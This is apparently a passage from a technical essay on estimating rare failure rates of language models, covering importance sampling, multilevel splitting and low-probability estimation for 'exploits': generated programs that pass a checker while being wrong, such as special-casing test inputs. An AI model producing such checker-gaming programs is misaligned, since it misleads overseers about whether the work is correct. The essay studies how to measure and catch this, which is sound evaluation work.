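Halving the second measured rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 would have lowered the forecast in the last row from 0.021 to 0.0056. A line fitted to ten points varies less than one fitted to two, but the paper acknowledges that its forecasts are sensitive to which queries are sampled.

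The main tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Using 100 to 1,000 requests, the method forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the requests. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error because they make a model seem safer than it is.

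The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact answer, which takes a single pass through the model. An exploit can take many forms, so measuring w this way would miss most of them. A smaller test was closer to what an exploit audit would need, because it estimated the probability that a keyword appeared anywhere in the output, using 100 or 500 sampled outputs per estimate. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were also much higher, which leaves less room for large errors on this scale.

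For rare exploits, the method would usually have too little data. In the earlier audit with 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, three tasks had one exploit each and the others had none. A rate of zero has a score of minus infinity, so the method would have three usable points instead of ten, all at the same rate of 0.01.

Importance sampling could supply the missing rates. Angell and colleagues tried a similar combination, but used the observed distribution of rates directly instead of fitting a line to its tail. They estimated rates for 7,725 reworded requests and used a random 30% to predict the highest rates among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate. However, the requests were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, and a random split would put rewordings of the same original in both groups, so the result applies more to new wordings of familiar requests than to new requests.

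### Splitting an exploit into stages

Some rare events consist of several steps that are each fairly likely, like the earlier exploit with w = 10^-6, which needs three changes to a program that each have a 1% chance. If the changes happen one after another, an analyst can save the state of each attempt that makes the first one, run many continuations from those states, and do the same again after the second. With 10,000 tries at each stage, the three estimated probabilities each have a standard error of about 10%, and their product has one of about 17%. Ordinary sampling would need 33 million attempts for the same precision. (The error is somewhat larger in practice, because many continuations share the same saved states.)

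Multilevel splitting extends this idea to events without natural steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the adaptive version, which Webb and colleagues applied to image-recognition networks in 2019. This version needs a score for how close each sample is to the event. It keeps the highest-scoring samples, replaces the rest with copies of those it kept, and randomly varies the copies without letting their scores fall below the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions of samples kept in each round. If each round keeps a tenth of the samples, an event with probability 10^-6 takes six rounds.

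The number of tests passed is an obvious score for programs, but it favours accepted programs in general rather than exploits in particular. On a task where the generator can write correct programs, most samples that reach the top score will probably be correct. The method would then estimate s, and the analyst would still have to find the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

Splitting can also strengthen the conclusion from a test with no successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues divided an agent's task into four milestones and ran the agent ten times from a prepared starting point at each. All forty runs failed. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would put the success rate below 8.8% with 97.5% confidence. If the milestone results can be multiplied, the same number of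 failures puts it below 0.0881^4, or 0.006%.

An agent can make fewer tries before the risk becomes serious if it keeps its progress when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each attempt at a milestone as one try. The chance of completing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. A search that saves partial progress towards an exploit is like the second case.

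Both results assume that the success rate measured from a prepared starting point is at least as high as the rate at the same point in any real attempt. This assumption fails if success at each step depends on the same cause. Suppose one attempt in a hundred adopts a strategy that makes all three steps of an exploit certain, and no other attempt completes any of them. Fresh attempts from each prepared stage will succeed 1% of the time, so the product of the three rates will be 10^-6. But the true exploit rate is 1%, ten thousand times higher. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't test the assumption, and they cite 2024 work by Højmark and colleagues in which milestone estimates could understate the success rate on the full task.

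### Estimating a rate without an example

Importance sampling and splitting both have to produce the event at some point. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that don't have to. They use the term low-probability estimation for finding the probability that a random input makes a model behave in a certain way, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. Their models always choose the most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Applied to programs, this would measure how often a random task leads to an exploit, rather than how often repeated attempts at one task do.

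An example from their paper shows why searching may be the wrong approach. Suppose a program computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular number, but if we treat the outputs as random, we can estimate that an input has a 1 in 2^256 chance of giving it.

Wu and Hilton applied this idea to the numbers a language model computes internally before choosing a token. Their best method of this kind splits each set of numbers into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. It gets more than four billion artificial combinations from 65,536 runs of the model and counts how many would produce the target token. They tested the method on three small models, using tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they had measured with 2^32 ordinary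 runs. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token.

Parulekar and Liu used the same models and data to examine how each method fails. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often found no suitable input and so gave an estimate of zero. Combining parts as if they were independent never gave zero, but the estimate was usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method, a form of splitting that works on the model's internal numbers, was closest to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.

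The top-ranked method depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. Before deployment, an estimate that is somewhat too high is usually safer than an estimate of zero. But these experiments all involved choosing a single token. Nobody has shown that the internal numbers can be used to predict whether a whole program will pass its tests but be wrong.

### Finding an exploit without measuring its rate

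Someone who only wants to know whether a checker has a gap can search for one deliberately. A single wrong program that the checker accepts proves the gap exists, and the developer can then repair it. Such searches are often quick. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes 100 separate searches against each of two deliberately faulty checkers, one for maths answers and one for commands to software tools. Within two tries, 94 searches had fooled the maths checker and 98 had fooled the command checker. All 200 succeeded within four tries.

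These figures don't estimate w for any language model. The searches drew from a fixed pool of answer templates written to expose common faults, which according to the paper doesn't represent what a trained model would write. A model might produce the same wrong answers once in ten attempts or once in ten billion.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* points out that a deliberate search can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice, or miss behaviour that ordinary use would reveal. A failed search therefore gives no upper limit on w, whereas a random sample that finds nothing does.

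If the analyst can calculate token probabilities, a deliberate search for exploits gives a lower limit on the generator's exploit rate, w. This rate must be at least the sum of P(x), the probability that the generator produces x, over all the different exploits x that the search finds. Suppose the search finds one exploit of 40 tokens, and the original generator gives each token a probability of 0.7. Then w is at least 0.7^40, or about 6 × 10^-7. The true rate could be thousands of times higher, because the same exploit can appear with other variable names, comments or layout.

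Wu and Hilton note that any method of finding failures can also be made into an importance sampler, as long as the analyst can calculate the ratio of probabilities. They did this with a known method for attacking language models. To be used this way, the search has to cover the different kinds of failure in roughly their natural proportions, which is much harder than finding a single failure.

### What would have to hold for programs

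Importance sampling on programs first requires access to P(x), the probability that the original generator assigns to program x. The method of Angell and colleagues needs the model's weights, so most outside evaluators of commercial models cannot use it. P(x) must also reflect the sampling settings in actual use.

Length is a harder problem, because P(x)/Q(x) is a product over all the tokens and the responses in these tests were short compared with a coding agent's. Suppose the ratio for each token typically differs from its average by about 10%, independently of the others. The uneven weights would then multiply the number of attempts needed by about 7 for exploits of 200 tokens and by about 500 million for exploits of 2,000 tokens. The altered generator would therefore have to behave almost exactly like the original except at the few points that decide whether an exploit happens.

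If a model writes out its reasoning before the program, the ratio has to cover the reasoning as well. Angell and colleagues give formulas for this case and for longer conversations but didn't test them. The probabilities of software tools' responses are the same for both generators, so they cancel out of the ratio.

Exploits must also be recognizable. As in an ordinary audit, false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate of a rare rate unless a person reviews every flagged program. In the sorting example, that means reading about 50 programs. This review does not catch exploits that the judge failed to flag.

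The altered generator also has to produce every kind of exploit that the original does. For harmful requests, the alteration has one clear aim, which is to make the model refuse less often, but exploits have less in common. One program may return an empty list, another may recognize the test inputs, and a third may handle every case except negative numbers. A generator altered to special-case the tests could make the first two kinds common and leave the third as rare as before, or make it rarer.

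Researchers could test this on the HumanEval programs that Stroebl and colleagues released, using only those from open-weight models. On a task with w = 0.01, 1,000 attempts determine the rate to within about 30%. If importance sampling gave a clearly lower figure from 100 attempts, researchers could search the original programs for the kinds of exploit that the altered generator had missed.
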